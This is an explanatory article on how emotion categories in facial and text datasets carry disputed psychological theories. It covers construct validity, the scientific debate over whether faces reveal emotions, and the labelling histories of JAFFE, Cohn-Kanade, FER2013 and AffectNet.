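# What models learn when training labels encode disputed scientific theories

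## How can a scientific theory end up in a dataset's labels?

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, recordings or sentences, each with a category name, or label. Engineers use these datasets for supervised learning, in which a program adjusts itself until it can predict the labels from the examples, and for testing the finished program. Many labels, such as "bicycle", are rarely disputed, but others come from scientific theories that researchers still debate. The main cases concern emotion. Dataset builders often sort faces and texts into a handful of "basic emotions", a list that comes from the theory that a few evolved emotions each have a characteristic, widely shared expression.

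A dataset might pair a photograph of a scowling woman with the label "anger". The label scheme is the full set of categories, together with the rules that annotators or software use to assign them. Anger is a construct, something researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Operationalisation is the step of choosing an observable stand-in for a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how some American hospital programmes use a patient's past care costs as the stand-in for how much care the patient needs. Two equally ill patients with unequal access to doctors will have different costs, so this stand-in gives different estimates of the same need.

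Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a label or score as a measure of its construct. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, which researchers establish by argument rather than by a yes-or-no check. The evidence has to be indirect because nobody can compare the label with the construct directly. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) summarises the argument of the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who proposed checking whether a measure relates to other things as theory predicts.

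### What the word "anger" can record

The label on the photograph has at least four possible meanings.

| What "anger" would mean | Where it comes from | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The woman felt angry | Her own report | Self-report label |
| Other people see anger in her face | Observers' judgements | Perceived-emotion label |
| Somebody asked her to look angry, or showed her something meant to anger her | The instruction or stimulus | Elicitation label |
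| Certain facial muscles moved | Trained coders or software, plus a rule linking the movements to "anger" | Action-unit code |

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), published by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen in 1978, is a method for describing visible facial movements. Each numbered movement, called an action unit, corresponds to the contraction of one facial muscle or a group of them. Action unit 4, for example, is the lowering of the brows that forms part of a scowl. FACS does not specify whether a movement expresses an emotion or anything else in the mind, so labeling action unit 4 as "anger" requires a further rule, which comes from a theory of emotion. Some datasets label micro-expressions, which are brief, faint facial movements usually defined as lasting at most half a second. Researchers who study them commonly describe them as involuntary.

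*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how far two of these four meanings diverge in a collection of acted Italian speech. The 431 speakers performed requested emotions, producing 6,902 clips in seven categories, and five listeners judged every clip. Individual judgements matched the requested emotion 66.4% of the time. Some mismatches may reflect poor acting and others poor listening, but neither label is simply a corrected version of the other, because they describe different things: the instruction given to the speaker and the emotion listeners heard, neither of which is necessarily what the speaker felt.

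Written text shows a similar gap. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 American social media users submit 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions in them from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. The researchers compared the outsiders' majority label with the writer's own using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Even the writers' labels may not record what they felt, because the instructions asked which emotions they believed the post expressed, and a person can write a cheerful post in a bad mood.

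### The route from theory to data

A theory enters a dataset's labels most visibly through the list of categories. According to *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), most datasets for recognising emotion in text use a small fixed set of labels, and several use Ekman's six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The same paper introduces a dataset with 251 emotion labels, which shows how widely the lists can vary. The choice often follows precedent. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they decide what a model should predict, and found that many start from a formulation somebody else has used. One suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0 because other admissions teams had done so. Teams can adopt a list of emotions in the same way, without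 having any opinion about the psychology behind it.

A dataset builder with six emotion categories needs pictures for each, and the easy way to get them is to ask people to pose. Psychologists did this long before engineers. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes a meta-analysis that pooled 87 experiments on how people judge emotion, mostly from faces; about 95% of them used posed expressions. People asked for an angry face make what they think one looks like, or as near to it as they can manage. For the *Masked Student Dataset of Expressions* (2023), seven volunteers inspected the images because students may fail to produce the requested expression. A majority vote decided whether to keep each label, change it or drop the picture. This was a sensible repair, but it also changed what the labels recorded, from the emotion requested to the emotion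 viewers perceived, while the category names stayed the same.

Engineers can also train classifiers on category labels that a dataset's original analysis did not directly use. JAFFE, for example, is a set of posed facial photographs whose creators wanted to compare observers' perceptions with a mathematical model. *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), which defends the dataset from its creators' side, points out that their analysis did not directly use the category labels or require the posers to feel anything.

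Annotators then learn the scheme. Learning FACS takes many weeks, and Barrett and colleagues put expert coders' agreement on individual action units at close to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Most emotion annotators get far less preparation. Li and colleagues, for example, gave theirs a list with definitions. Training makes annotators apply the rules consistently, whether or not the rules are correct. If low brows and tight lips count as anger in the manual, well-trained coders will agree on "anger" for the woman in the photograph whatever she was feeling.

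Choosing the permitted answers is a more contentious step. In 83 of the 87 experiments in the meta-analysis, participants could only choose from a fixed set of options. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* sets out critics' objection that such a list supplies the emotion concepts and lets people reach the expected answer by elimination. For example, a viewer who sees somebody cackling and may choose only among amusement, anger, sadness and boredom does not need much insight to pick amusement. *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement* adds that when the same few categories determine both the pictures and the answer options, a test assumes basic-emotion theory even if nobody states it.

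The fixed list of emotion words does not explain all of the agreement. *The forced choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions* reports an experiment in which participants could also answer that none of the terms was correct. Agreement on the classic expressions stayed above chance, adding four more emotion words did not change the pattern, and people did use the "none" option when they saw an unfamiliar expression. How much agreement remains depends heavily on the material, though. For *Chehre* (2026), a collection of videos in which people made expressions prompted by emoji, 1,242 student raters picked the best label or "None". Their agreement was only 0.305 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

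A "none of these" option may also matter more to people labelling their own emotions than to observers. In the customer-service conversations of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants occasionally chose "label not found" for their own emotions, but outside annotators never did.

Most training programs expect one label per example, so someone has to merge the annotators' answers. The names of the six classic expressions also came from merging answers. Stahelski, Anderson and colleagues (2021) recount in *Facial Expressions and Emotion Labels Are Separate Initiators of Trait Inferences* that Ekman and Friesen identified each expression by the word most participants chose, although some participants in very early research had called scowling faces disgusted. The merged file usually omits the minority answers. In the Italian speech data, 715 clips had a tie for first place,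 and Giordano and colleagues broke each tie by taking whichever category came first in the software's numbering. They say this makes the experiment repeatable but does not make the winning label a stronger consensus.

A dataset can instead store the spread of opinion. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) describes replacing the single labels in AffectNet, a large collection of face photographs, with distributions over several emotions, and acknowledges that there is no ground truth to check them against. A distribution can express doubt about which category fits a face, but not about the categories themselves, because all the probability must be divided among the emotions on the list.

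In the last step, scoring, researchers usually fix one category as the correct answer. *Subjective and objective difficulty of emotional facial expression perception from dynamic stimuli* notes that this is most often the one the actor was told to display. The choice of answer key changes the result. The best model in the Italian study scored 0.825 (the average share of clips it got right in each category) when the key was the requested emotion, but 0.746 when the key was the listeners' most frequent choice. Giordano and colleagues warn against reading the drop as a loss of ability, because the two scores belong to different tasks. Behind this is a philosophical worry that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work, that an engineer who sets out to measure a concept can end up predicting somebody's existing measurement of it, and the accuracy figure will look the same.

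### Three places where a dispute can lie

People who object to the word "anger" on the photograph may be objecting to different things, and the remedy depends on which.

Some people may doubt that a label's category exists. A supporter of constructed-emotion theory, for instance, may hold that "anger" names varied episodes that people learn to group together, rather than a single natural kind.

Someone may accept a category but doubt the signal used to infer it. For example, they may be sure that anger is real but refuse to infer it from a scowl, because people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating.

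Two annotators might also agree that the woman is irritated and that her brows show it, but disagree about whether irritation that mild should be labeled "anger" or "neutral".

Boundary disputes are the easiest to resolve, and both clearer rules and a record of how close each call was can help. They are also less worrying, since, as *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes, a changed label may mean only that the case lay near an edge, with little difference in the emotion itself. Doubt about the signal calls for other evidence, such as a self-report or knowledge of the situation. Collecting more labels under the same scheme cannot settle doubt about the category, because every annotator has to answer in the disputed terms. For constructs with several competing definitions, Jacobs and Wallach recommend that researchers at least state which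 one they are measuring, so that others can tell whether two results concern the same thing.

### Invalid labels and noisy labels

Dataset builders have a standard response to doubtful labels, which is to hire more annotators. It works against one sort of error only. Jacobs and Wallach explain the principle with a ruler. Each measurement of a person's height equals the true height plus some error:

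$$\hat{h}_n = h + \varepsilon_n$$

If the errors $\varepsilon_n$ are random and centred on zero, they cancel out, and the average of many measurements approaches the true height $h$. If the ruler has lost its first two centimetres, every reading is two centimetres too high, and the average approaches $h + 2$ as measurements accumulate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. A noisy label has random error, such as a tired annotator's slip, while an invalid label does not measure what it is named after, however carefully people assign it.

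Averaging judgements helps when the errors are random. In the Italian speech data, single judgements matched the requested emotion 66.4% of the time, but the most frequent of five judgements matched it for 79.1% of clips. The researchers could measure this improvement because they knew which emotion each speaker had been asked to perform.

Suppose that no such record exists for the scowling woman, that she was concentrating on a crossword, and that each annotator has an 80% chance of reading her scowl as anger. If five annotators judge independently and the majority decides, the label is wrong about 94% of the time. With twenty-five annotators, it is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. If she had been angry, the same votes would almost certainly have given the right label. The level of agreement is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires information from outside the vote, such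 as what she was doing.

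## What do psychologists dispute about emotion and the face?

Psychologists have argued for more than half a century about how reliably scowls indicate anger. Nearly all think faces carry information, but they disagree about whether that information is about particular emotions and whether it is strong enough for an observer to name the emotion from the face.

### Basic-emotion theory

Supporters of basic-emotion theory explain emotions through evolution. In *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, an essay in Emotion Researcher, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro describe emotions as helping people respond to threats and opportunities of evolutionary importance, such as a threatening adversary or a crying child. The facial movements may also have been useful in themselves, since widened eyes could help a frightened person spot a predator and a wrinkled nose could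 limit contact with spoiled food. According to van Heijst (2023), theorists agree on at least five basic emotions, Ekman's six except surprise.

A signal is of little use unless others can read it, so many supporters hold that expressing emotions and recognising them evolved together. Most of the classic evidence comes from studies of how people judge faces. If these supporters are right, such studies are also indirect evidence about how emotions move faces.

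Ekman and his colleagues collected the best-known part of this evidence around 1970 in small, remote societies, including the Fore of Papua New Guinea. In one version of the test, participants heard a short story about an emotional event and chose the matching face from two or three photographs. They usually chose the predicted face. Ekman also asked Fore participants to show how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. Then 34 American students judged videotapes of nine of these participants, choosing from six emotion words. Barrett and colleagues report that the students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. For surprise (27%) and fear (18%), they did no better than chance.

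The theory allows angry people to make different faces. Its supporters propose a prototype, a typical set of movements around which real expressions vary. They attribute larger departures to other influences, such as deliberate control and "display rules", which are learned habits about when to show or hide a feeling. James Russell, a long-standing critic, argues in *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (2015) that unless researchers specify the display rules in advance, they can explain away any happy person who doesn't smile, and no observation could count against the theory.

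Newer versions of basic emotion theory are looser. In *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), a published exchange between the rival camps, Keltner and Cordaro say they would rather drop the word "basic", because they think all emotions have distinct profiles and some evolutionary function. They count at least ten negative and eleven positive emotions under active study, many of which have no distinctive facial expression. For example, people can convey gratitude by touch but apparently not by face or voice, and a smile signals pride only when the head tilts back and the posture expands. In this version, expressions unfold over time and involve the voice, gaze and body, so even if the theory were correct, a still photograph of a face would miss much of the signal.

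### The rival accounts

Supporters of constructed-emotion theory expect angry people's expressions to vary, since they regard anger as a category that people learn from their culture. Somebody angry about an obstacle might scowl, laugh or stare blankly, depending on what helps in the situation. Russell, who holds a related view, compares emotions to constellations, in which the stars are real but the observer supplies the grouping. Russell accepts that people get angry, but claims that an angry episode consists of several processes, such as bodily changes, evaluations and actions, and that no separate thing called anger causes them.

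This account is hard to test because a wide range of findings would fit it. A sharper test would require experimenters to predict which face a person will make in a given context, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they rarely do this. Experimenters usually compare the basic-emotion prediction only with chance.

Appraisal theorists make more detailed predictions. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which a person checks in turn whether an event is sudden, whether it is pleasant, whether it blocks a goal, and whether they can cope with it. The result of each check moves the face directly, and the movements accumulate. In fear, a sudden event should raise the brows and upper eyelids, among other movements, and a sense of little control should later stretch the lips.

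The model predicts the lowered brow of a scowl, action unit 4, for four appraisals: that an event is sudden, that it is unpleasant, that it obstructs a goal, and that the person has the power to deal with it. A difficult crossword could therefore produce a scowl without any anger. Scherer and colleagues filmed 20 professional actors performing 13 emotions and found many of the predicted movements. Because the actors were imagining the events, the films are weaker evidence about spontaneous expressions.

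In the behavioural-ecology view, associated with Alan Fridlund, people use facial expressions to deal with other people. A smile may invite friendly contact whether or not the smiler is happy. Fridlund disputes Ekman's evolutionary argument, reasoning that an animal that automatically revealed its true state to rivals would be at a disadvantage. The most telling studies separate happiness from social interaction. Bowlers seldom smiled when they were happy but not interacting with anyone. Among winning judo fighters, the "Duchenne smile" depended more on whether the fighter was engaging with an audience than on how happy the fighter reported being. This smile raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips, and many researchers had taken it as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in another made it.

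People smile even when alone, and Fridlund answers that they may still have an audience in mind. This is plausible, but like the appeal to display rules, it is hard to disprove, because researchers cannot easily rule out an imagined audience. Keltner and Cordaro accept that signalling intentions is central to expression, and add that the intention and the feeling usually occur together.

Another group of researchers would determine the number of emotion categories from data. Cowen and Keltner (2021), in *Semantic Space Theory*, propose measuring how many distinct patterns occur in emotional behaviour, which concepts describe them best, and whether they have sharp boundaries. In an abstract on the website of the company Hume AI, Keltner, Brooks and Cowen describe emotion as blends of more than twenty states. On this semantic-space view, gradients connect the categories, so a face might lie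 between awe and surprise. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020) presents work in which researchers in this tradition applied machine learning to everyday behaviour.

### How often emotion and expression go together

Barrett and four other scientists reviewed whether the evidence justifies inferring emotions from faces, and set four criteria for judging this. They set aside the question of which theory is right.

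Reliability here means how often the predicted expression occurs when the emotion does, not the earlier sense of freedom from random error. Specificity is how rarely the expression occurs without the emotion. Generalisability is whether both hold across studies, situations and cultures, and validity is whether the person is really in that emotional state.

A person who reads anger from a scowl needs a probability that neither reliability nor specificity supplies alone:

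$$P(\text{anger} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{anger})\,P(\text{anger})}{P(\text{scowl})}$$

A facial expression can be linked to an emotion and still be a poor basis for inferring it. In a hypothetical example, a woman is angry 5% of the time, and she scowls 30% of the time when she is angry and 5% of the time when she is not. The chance that she is angry when she scowls is then 0.015 / 0.0625, or 24%. That is almost five times her overall rate of anger, but about three-quarters of the time when she scowls, she is not angry.

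In the largest meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants, the predicted face appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes. Averages for single emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31. Children filmed at home over four days scowled in about 16% of the situations that researchers coded as anger, and raised their voices in 42%.

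Specificity is harder to judge, since most studies do not report how often the face appears without the emotion, but the available examples suggest it may be low. In one experiment, researchers restrained the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry. The face predicted for anger appeared in 24% of the infants, and the face predicted for surprise appeared in 54%. The infants could not report what they felt, however, and some may have been more startled than angry. For adults, *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* concludes that no single empirical article clearly supports treating Duchenne smiles solely as signs of felt positive emotion.

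Studies of people blind from birth offer some support to each side. Their spontaneous facial expressions during emotional episodes resemble those of sighted people, which suggests that people don't have to learn these movements by watching others. But both groups make the predicted expressions with weak reliability at best.

Basic-emotion researchers have disputed the interpretation of a 2021 meta-analysis more than its numbers. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols reported an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones, with a correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of emotion and expression. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted signals. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion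 from the same analysis. It puts the association at up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and reports that it is larger than 76% of meta-analytic effects in personality and social psychology. The reply also argues that the association would have been larger if the meta-analysis had included some relevant studies it left out, such as those comparing the same person at different moments.

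The two sides use different standards. A correlation of 0.30 between emotion and expression is substantial for social psychology, but it means that they share only 9% of their variance, which leaves a lot of room for error in reading a single face.

Barrett and colleagues call reliability weak from 20%, moderate from about 40% and strong from 70%. Basic-emotion researchers proposed the 70% threshold, but for studies of perception, where it is the share of people who choose the expected word for a face. Barrett and colleagues say it would "presumably" also apply to how often people make the expected face. That threshold is reasonable for diagnosing emotions from faces, but too strict for testing whether emotions influence faces at all, because a real influence could easily fall below it.

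Keltner and Cordaro also object to how the studies induce and measure emotion. Laboratory events seldom resemble what frightens or enrages people in real life, and participants often report their feelings some time afterwards, when memory has begun to distort them. Random error in either measure weakens the observed correlation. If random error made up 40% of the variation in the reports and 20% of the variation in the facial scores, an observed correlation of 0.30 would correspond to a true one of about 0.43. That would strengthen the basic-emotion case but still leave most of the variation unexplained.

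Better instruments cannot easily settle the dispute, because no bodily measure identifies anger independently of human judgement. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. Researchers therefore have to compare faces with self-reports, observers' opinions or their own assumptions about what makes people angry.

### What professional actors do

Participants who are told to "look angry" after hearing one sentence about an insult may produce a stereotype. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied richer situations in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, using 604 photographs from two books in which professional actors respond to detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. A group of 839 people rated the scenarios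 for 13 emotions without seeing the faces, and three experts coded the actors' action units.

The researchers assigned each scenario to its highest-rated emotion and compared the actor's face with the predicted one using a match score:

$$m = \frac{2 \times \text{action units in both faces}}{\text{total action units in the two faces}}$$

One version of the predicted anger face has action units 4, 5, 7 and 23. An actor showing 4, 7 and 25 shares two of them and scores 4/7, or 0.57, on a scale where identical faces score 1.

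Fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate reliability, with median scores of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.44. Awe scored 0.63, but this was based on only two scenarios. The other emotions scored below 0.4, and restricting the analysis to the most intense scenarios did not raise the scores. The scores measure how much two faces overlap, so 0.44 does not mean that 44% of frightened actors made the fear face, and cut-offs designed for percentages of people may not suit these scores.

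The specificity results are similarly complicated, because they depend on how many scenarios each emotion had. For each emotion, Le Mau and colleagues calculated the share of matching faces that came from scenarios for other emotions, which is how often an observer would be wrong to infer that emotion from the face. Specificity was highest for anger, where about half of the scowls came from anger scenarios, which made up about a fifth of the collection. Scowls were therefore informative, but an observer who read every scowl as anger would still have been wrong about half the time.

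The team also used a clustering program to group the scenarios by their emotion ratings, without imposing the 13 categories. They chose the number of clusters that made the faces within each one most alike. Of the resulting 80 clusters, 34 showed at least moderate agreement. One of these resembled the predicted fear face, another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise, and the rest matched none of the commonly studied expressions. But ten of the twelve most consistent clusters contained only two to four photographs, and the faces in such small groups can look alike by chance.

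Finally, other participants rated the faces either alone or alongside their scenarios. Ratings of the scenario alone predicted ratings of the two together better than ratings of the face alone did (median correlations of 0.84 and 0.66). The face also influenced the combined ratings, and for anger its influence was at least as large as the scenario's.

One objection is that actors in photographs are posing. Their faces show how skilled performers portray an emotion, and nobody knows what they felt. Keltner and Cordaro's 2015 point about movement and the body also applies. Le Mau and colleagues could not code head movements from still pictures, so they had to simulate part of the data for pride, shame, embarrassment and amusement, and they recommend using moving images in future. But posed still photographs also supply most of the evidence that people recognise the basic emotions, so a critic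 who rejects them here gives up much of the evidence for universal recognition.

### Agreement across cultures

Agreement is high when people match faces to emotion words. A meta-analysis of 87 experiments, with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures, found that average agreement with the predicted emotion ranged from about 72% for fear to 93% for happiness when people judged faces from their own culture. For faces from other cultures, it ranged from 58% to 88%.

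Almost all of these experiments used forced choice, in which participants pick from a fixed set of answers. Critics say these answers supply the emotion concepts. Forced choice can also raise agreement in other ways. For example, a participant who can tell only whether a face looks pleasant or unpleasant will always match an angry story to a scowl rather than a smile, but will be right only 50% of the time when the choice is between a scowl and a pout. The average score therefore depends on which pairs the experimenter includes.

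There is also direct evidence that people answer by elimination. Russell describes experiments in which children and adults first matched familiar faces to familiar emotion words and then saw a new expression. They picked "pax", a meaningless word, because it was the one left over. By restricting the list of words, researchers have also led participants to agree that a frown shows fear.

Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues compared forced choice with a freer method in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020). The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt and gather much of their food in surroundings thought to resemble those of early humans, but as a modern people they are not a model of the past. In the first study, 43 Hadza and 45 American adults described six posed faces in their own words. The table gives the share who used the expected emotion word or a synonym.

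| Face | Expected emotion | Hadza | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | Anger | 67% | 69% |
| Smile | Happiness | 44% | 78% |
| Wide eyes | Surprise | 15% | 76% |
| Pout | Sadness | 12% | 76% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | Fear | 7% | 67% |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | 0% | 69% |

The average was 24% for the Hadza and 73% for the Americans. The similar figures for scowls overstate how alike the two groups were, because some Hadza participants also used their word for anger for the pout, the gasp and the wrinkled nose. The Hadza often described actions instead of feelings. Eighteen of them, for example, said that the pouting person was crying, which is a reasonable way to read the face.

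In the second study, participants heard a story that included an emotion word and chose between two faces. When the faces differed in pleasantness but not in arousal (how calm or agitated they looked), 43 of 48 Hadza participants scored above chance. When the faces were alike in both respects, 28 of 48 did. This suggests that telling pleasant from unpleasant accounts for much of the success in such tasks, but the Hadza group as a whole stayed above chance even on the hardest pairs. Basic-emotion researchers could take this remaining success as a sign of shared recognition. Gendron and colleagues suggest that some participants may instead have matched behaviour to the situation, such as by choosing wide eyes for a story about somebody who needs to look carefully.

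Ekman had objected to free labelling long before this study. He argued that much of what a face conveys is hard to put into words, that emotion terms do not translate neatly, and that scientists have no agreed way of deciding which answers count as synonyms. The first two objections have some merit here, because a dictionary of the Hadza language yielded only 21 clear terms for mental states, while English has hundreds of words for emotions alone. A low score may therefore partly reflect vocabulary. Barrett and colleagues reply that translation is also a problem in forced choice when the options are words.

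The Americans reached 73% without a list to choose from, but free labelling among Americans cannot show whether they share an evolved ability or a culture. To find out, researchers need to test more societies like the Hadza, and the results so far are mixed. Gendron and colleagues count eleven experiments in small-scale societies since 2008. Four, three of which used forced choice, had results consistent with universal recognition. The other seven found substantial variation.

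### What both sides accept

The two sides agree about the facts more than their conclusions suggest. Keltner and Cordaro put the correlation between predicted facial movements and reported emotion at 0.25 to 0.40 and call it weak, and the critics' average of about 0.30 falls inside that range. Barrett and colleagues agree that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than expected by chance. Neither side thinks that every angry person scowls or that every scowl means anger, and both say that context affects people's facial movements and how others interpret them.

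Psychologists disagree about why people express the same emotion in different ways. Basic-emotion researchers think each emotion has a core signal that culture, self-control and circumstance modify, while constructionists think there is no core signal and regard the scowl as one of many things that angry people do. Keltner and Cordaro predict that context should sway observers less when they can see and hear the whole person than when they see only a face. Testing this could help decide between the two views.

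## How are facial emotion datasets labelled?

Engineers who build facial emotion datasets have mostly taken their categories from one side of this dispute, partly for practical reasons. A program that learns from labelled examples needs pictures and a short list of answers, and basic-emotion researchers already had both. *Labels and Emotions* (Campolo, 2026) describes a 1969 study in which Ekman and colleagues started with 3,000 posed photographs and selected those that seemed to show a single pure emotion. People in several countries then chose one of six labels for each face. Having a program choose the labels instead turns the experiment into a machine-learning task.

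Psychologists also wanted help from computers. In 1992, Ekman estimated that coding one minute of facial movement took an hour, and that coders first needed about 100 hours of training. His estimate appears in the report of a meeting between emotion researchers and computer scientists, held for the US National Science Foundation. The report describes how a neural network could learn to classify small pictures of faces, and repeatedly cites the lack of a shared database for training one as a problem. Campolo argues that the two fields suited each other because both studied photographs of faces and relied on labels. This fit helps explain why the basic categories spread, but it is not evidence that they are correct.

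### Posed faces: JAFFE and Cohn-Kanade

The JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression) dataset dates from 1996. Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba (2020), in *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets (IVC Special Issue)*, describe how ten Japanese women photographed themselves while watching their reflections in a plastic sheet. The researchers gave them words for Ekman's six emotions and for an expressionless face, and each woman posed for three or four pictures per word, 219 in all.

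Posing favours prototypical expressions, though less so in JAFFE than in some other collections. According to *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, nobody coached the women photographed for JAFFE or showed them a face to imitate, and the researchers kept nearly every picture. The researchers who assembled a well-known set of Ekman's repeatedly selected the most prototypical images.

Each JAFFE picture has two kinds of label. Its file name contains a code for the requested expression, which is an elicitation label. The dataset also includes perceived-emotion ratings from female Japanese students, who scored how strongly each picture showed each emotion on a five-point scale. A face could score highly for both fear and surprise. The researchers averaged the scores, so they didn't have to choose a single emotion for each picture. Of the 92 students, 30 rated only five emotions and saw no fear poses,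 because fear ratings had varied more than the others in pilot experiments.

The highest-rated emotion matched the requested one for 81% of the pictures on average. The figure was at least 97% for happiness, sadness and surprise, but 25% for fear, not far above the 17% expected by chance. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants classified one of the anger poses as anger, compared with 34% of Americans. The code in the file name accurately records which emotion was requested, but it does not reliably indicate which emotion Americans saw.

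The Cohn-Kanade dataset covered facial movements as well as emotions from the start. *Comprehensive Database for Facial Expression Analysis* (Kanade, Cohn and Tian, 2000) describes 2,105 image sequences of 182 adults performing FACS action units. The version on the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's page *Cohn-Kanade AU-Coded Facial Expression Database* has about 500 sequences of 100 people, with action-unit codes and emotion labels.

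Ten years after the original Cohn-Kanade dataset, Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010) acknowledged in *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* that its action-unit codes were well validated but its emotion labels were not, because they recorded the emotion the experimenters had requested. For the extended version, they revised and validated the emotion labels and added some unposed smiles.

Validating a posed face can show that it contains the expected movements or looks angry to other people, but not what people's faces do when they are angry. If someone asked to pose anger makes an unexpected face, a checker will probably treat it as a failed pose, although a constructionist would expect that sort of variety.

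The dataset's creators knew that faces are ambiguous. In a chapter of the *Handbook of Face Recognition*, Tian, Kanade and Cohn write that expressions can convey intentions, thinking or physical effort as well as emotion. Context helps people interpret expressions, they add, but a pose in a laboratory has very little of it.

### The dispute over JAFFE

In 2019 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen used JAFFE as a central example in their essay "Excavating AI". In the passages that *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* reproduces, they state that JAFFE's purpose was to help machine-learning systems recognise emotions in new pictures. They also argue that its labels rest on hidden assumptions, including that emotions are valid visual concepts, that there are six of them plus a neutral state, and that a woman's expression has a fixed relationship to her true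 emotional state. They add that because the women were acting, a picture labelled "angry" shows somebody mimicking anger.

Michael Lyons, one of JAFFE's creators, replied that almost all of this was wrong. The team wanted to test their model of how the brain's visual system might represent faces. They compared the model's calculations of how similar the pictures were with similarities derived from the students' ratings. A file supplied with the pictures warns that they are "never pure expressions of one emotion" and that each label names the expression the woman was asked to make. Lyons says the team never claimed that only six emotions exist or that the pictures reveal what the women felt. He also objects that Crawford and Paglen exhibited more than a hundred of the pictures without permission, contrary to the terms of use.

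The documents support Lyons's account of why the team made JAFFE. Ratings on six scales were central to their experiment, and a team that wanted only to train a classifier would have had little use for them. But Lyons and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their method could form the basis of an expression classifier, and Lyons recalls that a visiting researcher, Zhengyou Zhang, proposed training a neural network on the pictures in 1997. That network learned from the pose labels. Lyons and colleagues also describe the face as displaying cues to emotional state, which assumes some link between the face and emotion, though one much weaker than a fixed relationship.

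Crawford and Paglen's criticism fits the way many engineers later used JAFFE better than it fits the way the team made it. An engineer who keeps the code in the file name and ignores the ratings has one basic emotion per face. That file can be good evidence of the expression a person was asked to pose but poor evidence of what they felt. Lyons accepts that users who have not read the documentation might take the labels to be about emotions. By 2007, so many studies had used JAFFE this way that Lyons publicly questioned their value, warning that classifying these expressions was a different problem from recognising emotion.

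### Faces from the web: FER2013 and AffectNet

Posed collections are small, and by the 2010s engineers wanted many more faces in more natural settings. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how two researchers built FER2013 with Google's image search. They combined 184 emotion keywords, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity to make nearly 600 searches, and kept the first 1,000 results of each. Human labellers then rejected pictures that seemed to have the wrong label. For a contest, two of the organisers sorted the keywords into seven categories taken from an earlier dataset: Ekman's six emotions and neutral. The final dataset had 35,887 small greyscale pictures, including 8,989 labelled as happiness but only 547 as disgust.

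A search for "enraged man" mostly finds pictures that someone has already associated with those words, for instance in a caption. The labellers could reject a picture, but they did not name the emotion themselves. This procedure probably excludes many of the cases that matter most to the psychological dispute. If an enraged man has a blank expression, a labeller is likely to discard his picture. A woman scowling over her crossword may never appear in the results, because her caption would mention the crossword rather than anger.

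Goodfellow and colleagues report no measure of agreement between the FER2013 labellers. Ian Goodfellow did test how well people could predict the labels, and found an accuracy of about 65%, give or take 5 points. People scored about 68% on 1,500 pictures of laboratory members acting out the same seven expressions. Goodfellow inferred that any labelling errors in FER2013 did not make the task much harder for humans. The comparison supports that inference, but it provides little evidence about whether the labels are valid. The correct answer for each acted picture was the expression the person had been asked to make, so the two scores show that people found a search-based label about as hard to guess as a requested pose.

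*AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) also started from searches, using 1,250 queries in six languages. The people who wrote the non-English queries favoured those that returned many faces showing the intended emotion, so their own ideas of how an emotion looks influenced the selection. After a tutorial and practice sessions with feedback, twelve paid annotators at the University of Denver labelled about 450,000 images, so the search term did not automatically become the label.

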